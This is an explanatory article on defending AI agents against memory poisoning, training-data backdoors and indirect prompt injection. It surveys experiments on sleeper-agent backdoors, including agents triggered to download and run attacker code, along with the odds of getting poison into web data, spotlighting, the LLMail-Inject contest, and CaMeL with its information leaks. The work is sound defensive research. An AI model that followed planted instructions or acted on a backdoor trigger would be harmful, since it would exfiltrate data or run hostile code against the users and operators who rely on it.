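The strictest rule uses a seven-point checklist and a second model that looks for signs of tampering. It let through about 15% of attacks on three of the four models, but 77% on the small Llama model. When the team added a check each time the agent recalled a memory, fewer than 12% of attacks succeeded on the three stronger models and about 20% on Llama, with little loss of usefulness. The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the team chose the weights in its formulas by intuition. Checking at recall matters because a note can look harmless when the agent saves it. *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied only when a memory is saved are much weaker against more complicated attacks, such as false information split across several entries, or entries that stay dormant until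 a particular situation arises.

Asking the user before saving a memory would suit the "Summarize with AI" button, since the question would appear just after the click. Zhang and colleagues recommend confirmation for sensitive entries, although they tested only other defences. The question should name the source, because "Save Priya's new address, from an email by an unknown sender?" helps the user judge the request much better than "Save Priya's new address?"

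Separate memories for each user stop one customer of the kitchenware shop from planting a note that affects another. They don't help when an attacker emails the victim, because the agent writes the false note into the victim's own memory. Separating memory by purpose can help there. *ZoneClaw* (2026) describes an agent that keeps outside claims in a separate zone, where it can remember them but can't treat them as authority to act. This doesn't require the agent to recognise an attack. *ZoneClaw* also documents a test in which the zones worked as designed, but the agent failed at its legitimate task when its planning part handed over to its acting part.

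An expiry date on stored notes would limit how long an undetected planted note can do harm. It suits notes about a temporary project better than notes about a food allergy, which the user would have to keep confirming. It may also come too late to stop an attack on an invoice the user expects to pay next week. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure what happens to false memories over weeks of use, so their results can't show how much an expiry date would help.

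An operator can avoid relying on memory where a planted instruction would do the most damage. The shop's assistant can remember that a customer likes email, but the refund software should take her bank details from her account record, whatever the notes contain.

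## Model poisoning with 250 documents

Model poisoning puts the unwanted behaviour in the model's weights, so there is no text for an operator to find and delete, as there is with a planted memory or a poisoned document. The kitchenware shop could check every line of its system prompt, tool descriptions and retrieved pages and see nothing wrong.

The attacker usually wants a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a particular phrase, is in the context. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a conditional instruction that the model has learned. Some researchers call a model with a backdoor a sleeper agent. The trigger may be a harmless-looking phrase that an input filter is unlikely to remove.

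Attackers can also hide ordinary malware in a model's files, so that it runs when someone loads the model. Malware scanners can look for this code, but they can't identify what a model has learned.

### The experiment of October 2025

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025), a study by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested how much poisoned text a backdoor requires. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They repeated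 each combination of model size, data amount and number of poisoned documents for a total of three runs.

The poisoned documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This is fairly harmless, and researchers can measure it as soon as the main training ends. The team used perplexity, which is high when a text consists of improbable tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n)

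Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ of the second, and so on. The perplexity is 20 if every token has a probability of 1 in 20, and 300 if every token has a probability of 1 in 300. The team had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The last column below gives approximate values from Anthropic's published charts.

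| Model size | Training tokens | Poisoned share with 250 documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, yet the smallest was affected least.

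Earlier research usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, for example 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. Under this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. If the attack had depended on the share, and 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would have needed about 5,400. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which could make up for the dilution.

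The team tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so 250 isn't a precise threshold. The figure applies to this one behaviour, and 13 billion parameters is small compared with leading commercial models.

The team found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. It used OpenAI's public API to teach GPT-3.5-turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests that included a trigger, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the dataset.

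### Getting text into a training set

Souly and colleagues put the documents into the training data themselves. A real attacker would have to publish text and hope that a developer collects and keeps it. Anthropic argues that getting text into the training data was always the attackers' main difficulty, and that learning that 250 documents may be enough therefore helps them less than it helps defenders.

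Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted as comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments on stored copies of web pages, then applied the filters that developers used for an open training set called Dolma 3:

chance of inclusion = 3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

The first figure is the share of pages with comments, the second is the share of comments that survive when software extracts a page's text, and the third is the share of those that pass the filters. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Most of those pages have no comments section, so the attacker would post far fewer comments than that.

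But combining the two studies like this is doubtful. The simulated comments averaged about 38 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments would have the same effect. Websites may also block automated posting in ways that a stored page doesn't reveal, and large laboratories may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims, such as that one car brand is better than another. *Be Kind, Rewrite*, discussed below, proposes rewriting as a defence.

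Instead of planting documents on the web, an attacker can tamper with a model that others will download. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. An attacker may not need to train the model. According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), editing fewer than ten neurons could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. The attacker would still have to persuade people to use the altered copy.

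### Harmful behaviour and later training

After the main training on web text, called pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. To test whether their German backdoor would survive this, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and similar training brought it close to zero on an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They didn't test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive.

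Those examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training teaches refusal, so it may also contradict a backdoor that makes a model answer dangerous questions. It is less likely to contradict a planted behaviour that the developer never thought of.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor of that kind. When the trigger appeared, an agent would run a command that downloads and starts an attacker's program. The team poisoned only the pretraining data, then turned the models into agents with three stages of clean training. In one version the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. In the other it was ordinary text, a company's name in a file path, which could already be on the victim's computer. This was how often the finished agents produced the command at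 least once in 32 tries:

| Model size | Ordinary text as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The strongest backdoor persisted through the clean training, succeeding on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last. The chance on any single try was lower. If it were the same for every prompt, a chance of about 8% per try would produce the 92.7% over 32 tries, because 1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93. An 8% chance is still serious for an agent that encounters the trigger many times a day.

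These results required roughly 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training data, far more than the gibberish did. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% for the full amount in a comparable run. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with 20 times as many documents scored only 0.8%, so the low figures are noisy. The team didn't try small amounts with the more effective trigger. Nobody has yet shown that 250 documents can make an agent run hostile commands.

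Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues found the opposite. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters to prefer one company over its competitor, again poisoning 0.1% of the data. Before instruction training, the smallest and largest models favoured the chosen company by about 19 percentage points more than clean models did. Afterwards, the gap was still 7.4 points for the smallest model but only 2.6 for the largest.

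The results may differ because the studies tested different kinds of behaviour. A preference between brands has no trigger, so it can affect ordinary answers, and later training on ordinary answers may correct it. A backdoor stays inactive during clean training, which leaves little for that training to correct. The studies also used different models and data, and neither tested a model close in size to a leading commercial one.

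Experiments on removing backdoors have also had mixed results. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that backdoors they had deliberately trained into models survived several kinds of safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that ordinary safety training isn't a dependable way to remove backdoors, but cites later work in which a specialised method improved removal even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

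### Finding a backdoor

Ordinary evaluation does little to detect this kind of poisoning. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for clean models, and the poisoned agents never produced the hostile command on a standard set of command-line tasks. According to *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026), safety benchmarks can reveal poisoning that makes a model generally more compliant with harmful requests, but may miss behaviour that depends on a trigger.

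Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for the trigger in the model itself. It relies on three findings about models with backdoors:

- They tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, so the right prompting can get them to repeat fragments, sometimes including the trigger.
- When the trigger is present, the model pays attention to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable.
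- A partial or slightly wrong trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious pieces and ranks them by how strongly they produce these effects. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that, for backdoors with a fixed output, the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of raising no false alarms.

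Microsoft says the scanner works less well when the trigger produces varied outputs, such as different pieces of insecure code, and that it may miss other types of backdoor. An attacker could also train a model not to react to inputs that only resemble the trigger, which would weaken the third clue. The scanner needs the model's files, so operators who can access a model only through an API can't use it.

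*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another detection method. When tested on a known sleeper agent, it ranked phrases similar to the trigger first, although none of them set off the backdoor. An investigator would get a useful clue but no proof. Linear probes, which need little compute and which Anthropic uses against jailbreaks, have also detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. In controlled tests, they gave bad cases a higher score than normal ones more than 99% of the time. Using a probe doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it has to run while the model is in use.

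For tampering with individual neurons, Microsoft found that AI agents built on leading models can identify the anomalous edits.

Developers can also try to keep poison out by tracking the provenance, or source, of each piece of training text. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, treating comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to see what strangers have added. But if a small fixed number of documents is enough, a filter has to catch nearly every poisoned document. One that removed 95% of 10,000 poisoned documents would leave 500, twice the 250 that the gibberish attack needed.

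### Experiments and real attacks

In all these studies, researchers poisoned the models themselves, and none of the studies identifies a commercial model that an attacker has backdoored through its training data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some people want to corrupt such models, but that doesn't mean they will succeed. A working backdoor might go unnoticed until someone used the trigger, so the lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring.

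The risk is probably higher for open models and shared datasets, because an attacker can alter a copy and publish it under a plausible name. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) warns that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

### What an operator that rents a model can do

The shop can't inspect the weights of a model it rents, and providers seldom publish their training data. But the shop can ask the provider where the data came from, how it was screened and whether anyone tests for backdoors. It should also find out which model it is getting, particularly if it buys through a reseller that might substitute an altered copy. An operator that downloads a model can get it from the original developer, check the developer's signature and run a scanner. However, the developer may have signed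 the model without knowing that its training data was poisoned.

After each update, the operator should repeat its regression tests before moving customers to the new version. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests and signed updates to guard against hostile fine-tuning. These tests can catch a general loss of safety and some crude backdoors, but they provide almost no evidence about a trigger they don't include, however many times the operator runs them.

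An operator has most control over its own fine-tuning data, and the GPT-3.5-turbo result suggests that it should focus its effort there. Suppose the shop fine-tunes a model on 10,000 old support chats. Fewer than a hundred bad examples might be enough for a backdoor, and a random sample of 200 chats would contain at most two of them on average. A customer writes only one side of each chat, so bad examples may be more likely to come from a contractor who edits the answers or a dataset bought from a stranger. The shop should record who supplied each example, restrict who can change the set and keep an untouched copy. If it later distrusts a supplier, it can remove that supplier's examples and fine-tune again from the original model.

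Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to control what an agent does than to guarantee clean training data. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue a command, and software can block the command or ask a person to approve it first.

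## Microsoft's filtering and marking of untrusted input

Input sanitisation means screening or changing text before the model reads it. An application can use it against indirect prompt injections because they arrive as text, but a text filter can't find a backdoor in a model's weights. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) describes how the company combines input sanitisation with other protections. It appeared in July 2025, a month after Aim disclosed EchoLeak, and Microsoft has added to the protections since.

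Microsoft calls a defence deterministic if it guarantees that a particular attack will fail, however the model behaves. A probabilistic defence only makes the attack less likely to succeed.

| Layer | What it does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Tells the model not to take instructions from outside text | Probabilistic |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart | Probabilistic |
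| Prompt Shields | Screens text for injections with a classifier | Probabilistic |
| Access controls | Limit which files the assistant can use | Deterministic |
| Blocked routes | Stop known ways of sending data out, such as images from unknown sites | Deterministic |
| User consent | Holds an action until the user approves it | The wait is deterministic, but the user's judgement isn't |

Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, but nobody has found a deterministic way to detect an injection. Microsoft therefore assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to stop them from doing harm.

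A deterministic rule can still have a gap, as EchoLeak showed, and an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

### Screening text with a classifier

Microsoft trained Prompt Shields on known injections in several languages and keeps updating it as new techniques appear. When it flags a text, the application has to block the text or respond in some other way.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) advised customers to also use Prompt Shields on the descriptions and results of outside tools. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that its email security product would look for prompt injections in incoming mail and quarantine the clearest cases. The feature is on by default for certain plans.

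When attacks are rare, even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms, as AdvGuard would on a busy service. Suppose a filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. Among a million harmless inputs and 100 attacks, it flags about 10,000 harmless inputs and 99 attacks, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is a real attack. At a minute per flag, checking them all would take about 168 hours. If the application blocks flagged text automatically, about 10,000 harmless inputs don't reach the assistant.

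As with jailbreaks, the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of passing, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will pass.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a 2025 test by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The single-attempt figure therefore greatly understates what a persistent attacker can do. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100. The slower rise suggests that some test situations were much harder to attack than others.

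### Spotlighting

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed three ways for an application to mark text from outside. A customer's message, "My kettle arrived cracked", shows the difference:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text: << My kettle arrived cracked >>.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words: My^kettle^arrived^cracked.
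- Encoding rewrites the text in a standard code. In base64, "kettle" becomes "a2V0dGxl".

In each case the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

A Microsoft team tested the method on 1,000 documents containing instructions to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, a plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference, and adding delimiters cut the attack's success rate by about half. Datamarking cut it from roughly 50% to 3.1% when the model summarised documents, and to 8.0% when it answered questions about them. With encoding, the rates were 0.0% and 1.8%.

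According to the paper's summary, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to below 2%. On GPT-3.5-Turbo, only encoding brought the rate that low, and it made the model much worse at ordinary tasks. Some of the protection may have come from the model's difficulty reading encoded text, which would also make it less likely to follow instructions hidden there. GPT-4 handled encoded text well, and datamarking alone reduced its attack success rate on question answering to 1.0%.

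Hines and colleagues recommended encoding for the strongest models and datamarking for others. They advised against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns which symbol the application uses can imitate it. Microsoft now chooses its delimiters at random. The study tested crude attacks on models that are now long out of date.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports a test of the method on Google's Gemini and questions why it works. Inserting a marker into emails every eight characters made the model much less likely to act on planted instructions and mostly preserved the quality of its summaries. But the paper concludes that the markers worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted instruction.

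Hines and colleagues intended the marks to constantly remind the model where the text came from. If the Gemini researchers are right, the marks make the model worse at recognising the instruction, rather than teaching it to distrust marked text. The protection would then depend on how the text splits into tokens, and the researchers expected it to work poorly in some languages.

### Why the solution for databases doesn't carry over

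Programmers faced a similar problem with SQL, the language software uses to give commands to databases. Suppose the kitchenware shop's website lets staff look up orders by surname. If the site is badly written, it pastes whatever they type into the middle of a command. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a piece of SQL instead of a name and can change what the command does, for example so that it returns every customer's orders.

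A parameterised query prevents SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with an empty slot for the customer's surname, and the database receives the command and the surname separately. The command is fixed before the slot is filled, so the surname can't change what it does. If someone types SQL into the search box, the database searches for a customer with that text as a surname and finds no match.

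Spotlighting marks a stranger's text to separate it from the operator's instructions, but the marks enter the same sequence of tokens as everything else, so they only influence the model's prediction. A language model has no equivalent of the slot that a parameterized SQL query reserves for data, which is why David C of the NCSC considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A developer who believes it may expect a complete fix.

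He also worries about how long SQL injection, the simpler problem, lasted. It is nearly 30 years old. Attacks peaked around 2010, when most websites used databases but few had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made them rare. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and he fears a similar wave of breaches.

David C still sees value in marking text because it makes an attack harder. He is more wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He is also more wary of any product whose seller claims to "stop" injection. He suggests that a language model may be unsuitable if the operator can't tolerate the remaining risk.

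### The LLMail-Inject contest

In December 2024 Microsoft opened a public contest against several of these defences. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 submissions over two phases, including 208,095 different texts. Each participant wrote an email to a simulated assistant. To win, they had to get the assistant to retrieve the email and send a message that its user hadn't asked for, without any defence detecting the attack.

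The organisers told participants which defence they faced and, after every attempt, which steps had succeeded. Participants couldn't see the model's answers, but they were allowed unlimited failed attempts.

Besides spotlighting and Prompt Shields, the contest included two other detectors. One was an "LLM judge", a second language model that the organisers prompted to look for injections. The other was TaskTracker, which compares the model's activations before and after it reads the outside text and uses a linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers, to detect whether the text has changed the model's task.

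The second column below shows what share of the teams that tried one scenario from the first phase eventually succeeded. In that scenario, GPT-4o-mini ran the assistant and the attacker had to obtain a figure from another email. The third column is an average over all four scenarios and counts only teams that succeeded.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Failed attempts before first success |
|---|---|---|
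| Prompt Shields | 60% | 89 |
| Spotlighting | 53% | Not reported |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 |
| LLM judge | 32% | 506 |
| All of them together | 17% | Not reported |

The number of attempts varied greatly between teams. The contest also had no undefended version in its first phase, so the results are more reliable for ranking the defences than for measuring how much each one helped. With Phi-3, a small open model, spotlighting blocked almost every attack when the assistant had many emails to read. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't process the marked text properly, which would also have made it a poor assistant.

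Prompt Shields did worst because many of the attacks read like ordinary work email. When the team later ran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase attacks that had made the assistant try to send a message, Prompt Shields caught 60% and the LLM judge 99.4%. The judge costs much more to run. A combination of detectors caught 99.8%.

Fewer than 1% of first-phase submissions passed every step. This is consistent with one team in six beating all the defences together, because each team could keep trying.

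The attackers also faced a trade-off, because wording forceful enough to influence the model was apparently easier to recognise. The assistant tried to send a message in about 4% of cases where no detector flagged the email, and in about 19% of cases where one did.

For the second phase, in spring 2025, the organisers strengthened the defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. Nobody then got past the full set of defences with GPT-4o-mini. The organisers had changed many things at once, so they can't tell which change mattered most. This phase was also shorter and attracted fewer new participants.

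### Training models to rank instructions

Microsoft's layers work alongside training that teaches models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt first and tool results, such as emails and web pages, last. The training includes examples in which these sources conflict. For instance, a web page might contain an instruction to email the conversation to a stranger, and the developer rewards the model for ignoring it and answering the user's question. The model should still follow user requests that don't conflict with the system prompt.

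This training is another probabilistic defence. GPT-4o-mini had it and was harder to attack in the contest than Phi-3, but the two models differ in many other ways.

Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed attacks from the contest on other models. The attacks succeeded 58% of the time on GPT-4o, 47% on GPT-5 mini, about 23% on GPT-5 and 32% on Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist injection. On earlier benchmarks, attacks had succeeded less than 5% of the time on SecAlign and, in tests of agents, at most 0.2% of the time on GPT-5. Those benchmarks mostly use small sets of attacks built from fixed templates, so low success rates on them may be a poor guide to how well a model resists attacks that people write by hand.

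Models improved considerably during 2026, but how well they resist attacks depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat compared results from Anthropic's February system card, or safety test report, for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. With 200 attacks, the figure was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards.

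Later in the year, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if one scenario in 43 were vulnerable, a random set of 129 would still include no vulnerable ones about 5% of the time. In a broader test by Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

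Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was the company's most robust model so far on an external benchmark of indirect injection. Its *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included.

OpenAI's results show that indirect attacks are much harder to resist than direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, about 75 times the rate. An agent has to use the emails and web pages it reads, so it can't simply ignore them. These percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's own test environments and don't measure how likely an operator is to suffer a breach.

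No company's tests show that a model is immune. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Whether layers raise the attacker's cost

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, including spotlighting, and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time.

Defenders reply that a layer of defence can be useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Microsoft says that probabilistic defences "increase the difficulty of performing the attack", and the contest supports this. Successful teams needed nearly six times as many attempts against the LLM judge as against Prompt Shields. Judging by the 60% success rate against Prompt Shields, the full set of defences stopped most of the teams that would otherwise have got through.

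Tests by Anthropic support the same conclusion. They used an automated attacker that adapted over 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, its success rate was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with an older set of safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones, so adding a layer doesn't guarantee much extra protection.

Failed attempts can also reveal an attacker. David C advises operators to log what the model reads and which tools it calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries to get the wording right. A company that receives 500 strange emails has a chance to notice them before one works.

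This argument is weaker for a widely sold product. An attacker can buy a subscription, practise on their own account where the victim's security team can't see the attempts, and send only the finished attack. They can also email 500 companies once each. If one attempt in 500 works, each company's risk is small, but the attacker can expect about one success.

Layered defenses are therefore most convincing where a single successful attack does limited damage. They are a poor reason to let an agent read strangers' email and move large sums of money in the same task.

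### Fixed rules and approval in 2026

The deterministic layers have limits too. Microsoft's June 2026 post gives the example of a finance team's agent that uses an outside firm's tool to check suppliers' bank details. The agent reads the tool's description to learn how to use it, and someone changes that description to also require a summary of unpaid invoices. When an employee asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the firm the summary along with its request.

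Rules about access and destinations don't stop this. The company had approved the tool, the employee was allowed to see the invoices, and the data went to an approved server. Microsoft recommends a further rule that inspects the contents of each request and can block sensitive data. This rule can reliably recognise data in a fixed format, such as a card number, but a summary in ordinary prose may be harder to catch. Microsoft also advises companies to review changes to a tool's description as carefully as changes to a system prompt. The example is a composite, and Microsoft doesn't identify any company that lost data this way.

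User consent could have stopped the transfer if the agent had shown the employee what it was about to send. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to send it. This works well for one email at a time. But an agent may take hundreds of actions a day, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* acknowledges that asking a person to approve each important one "scales poorly, erodes vigilance" and removes much of the agent's usefulness.

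The company's newer approach asks for approval less often. Software labels each piece of data with the people who may read it and with whether its source is trusted. When the agent combines several pieces, the result keeps the strictest labels. Suppose Alex's agent reads an email from Priya that contains sales figures and another from Marco, who isn't allowed to see them. The agent then drafts a reply to Marco:

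readers of the reply = {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

∩ selects the people who appear in both lists. Marco isn't among them, so the software won't let the agent send him the reply without Alex's approval. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the result would have been {Alex, Marco}, and the agent could have replied without asking Alex.

These checks work without recognising an injection, and a planted instruction can't change the labels, but the labels have to be right. Microsoft worked with GitHub to label material from private code repositories as trusted and from public ones as untrusted. If an employee copied a stranger's text into a private repository, the software would presumably treat it as trusted. Support for this in GitHub's command-line coding agent is still experimental and doesn't yet cover all the agent's tools.

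## CaMeL, a design that isolates untrusted text

Microsoft's labels restrict what an agent can do with untrusted text after reading it. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich that also keeps this text away from the model that decides what the agent will do. CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", where a capability is a label on a piece of data, much like Microsoft's.

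### Two models instead of one

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposed splitting an assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads text from outside. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages but has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes material between them.

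If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model outputs a request for a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2 and shows it to the user. The privileged model receives only the names, so an instruction hidden in the email can't reach it.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad" because it makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use. A single programming mistake that let outside text through to the privileged model would also undo the protection.

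The CaMeL paper describes another weakness. When the privileged model requests someone's email address, a planted instruction can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only a variable name such as VAR3, so it can't detect the swap and sends the user's document to the attacker.

### One request, line by line

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the team's main example. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

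The privileged model, or planner, sees this request and the tool descriptions, but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, the program might look like this:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_reader("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_reader("name of the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(title)
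send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one line at a time. It fetches the notes and passes them to the quarantined model, or reader, which returns an address and a title. The program can require the address to have the form of an email address, so the reader can't return a paragraph of instructions instead.

The interpreter also labels every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each label records where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it is as untrustworthy as they are. The file's sharing settings might allow the user and Bob to read the document. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, for example that every recipient of a document must already be allowed to read it. Bob is allowed to read this one, so the email goes out.

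Suppose someone has edited the notes to tell the assistant to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The planner never reads that instruction. The reader does and may try to follow it, but it has no tools, and the program has no line that opens the inbox.

The sentence could still get the reader to return the stranger's address as Bob's. The interpreter would then find that this address isn't among those permitted to read the document, and would stop the email or ask the user.

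A false address gets through if the policy allows it. For example, if a company lets the assistant send documents to any colleague, a dishonest colleague could put their own address in the notes. A false title can also get through. If Bob may read two documents and the notes contain the wrong title, he gets the wrong document, because the policy doesn't check which one he asked for.

A stricter policy could require the user to approve any address taken from the notes. An attentive user would then catch the dishonest colleague, but the policy would also interrupt the user when the address really was Bob's.

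### What CaMeL guarantees

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define the main guarantee, control-flow integrity. An agent has this property if it can only follow a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan runs, but it can't add a new one. For example, if the plan says to search the user's contacts when the notes contain no address, someone who edits the notes can decide whether the search happens, but can't make the agent take a step that isn't in the plan.

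If the operator supplies policies, CaMeL also guarantees that no tool call goes ahead unless the policies allow it. Both guarantees hold even if the reader obeys every planted instruction, so they don't depend on recognising an attack. They do depend on several assumptions:

- The user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, list the trusted request as a limitation. If the user pastes a stranger's text into it, the planner reads that text. An altered tool description, as in Microsoft's finance example, would reach the planner too.
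- The labels are correct, and the policies forbid what the operator wants to prevent.
- The interpreter notices every way in which one value can depend on another.

The released interpreter doesn't fully meet the last of these conditions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that reveals whether a bank balance is high. The program starts with a public note that the customer is rich and changes it only if the balance is low. CaMeL marks the note as secret when the line that changes it runs. If the balance is high, that line never runs, so the note stays public and reveals the high balance.

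Another leak is in the loop that reruns a program after a failure, because the interpreter doesn't track information that passes through the loop. A secret can determine whether a policy blocks an attempt, so each rerun can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question about the secret. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million values, enough to work out a bank balance of up to about a million pounds to the nearest pound. CaMeL censors some error messages to limit this leak, but offers no formal guarantee.

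Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, that closes these gaps, and used the proof checker Lean to prove that its tracking is sound. The proof covers the software that runs the agent's program, but the operator still has to label the data correctly and choose sensible policies.

### Results on AgentDojo

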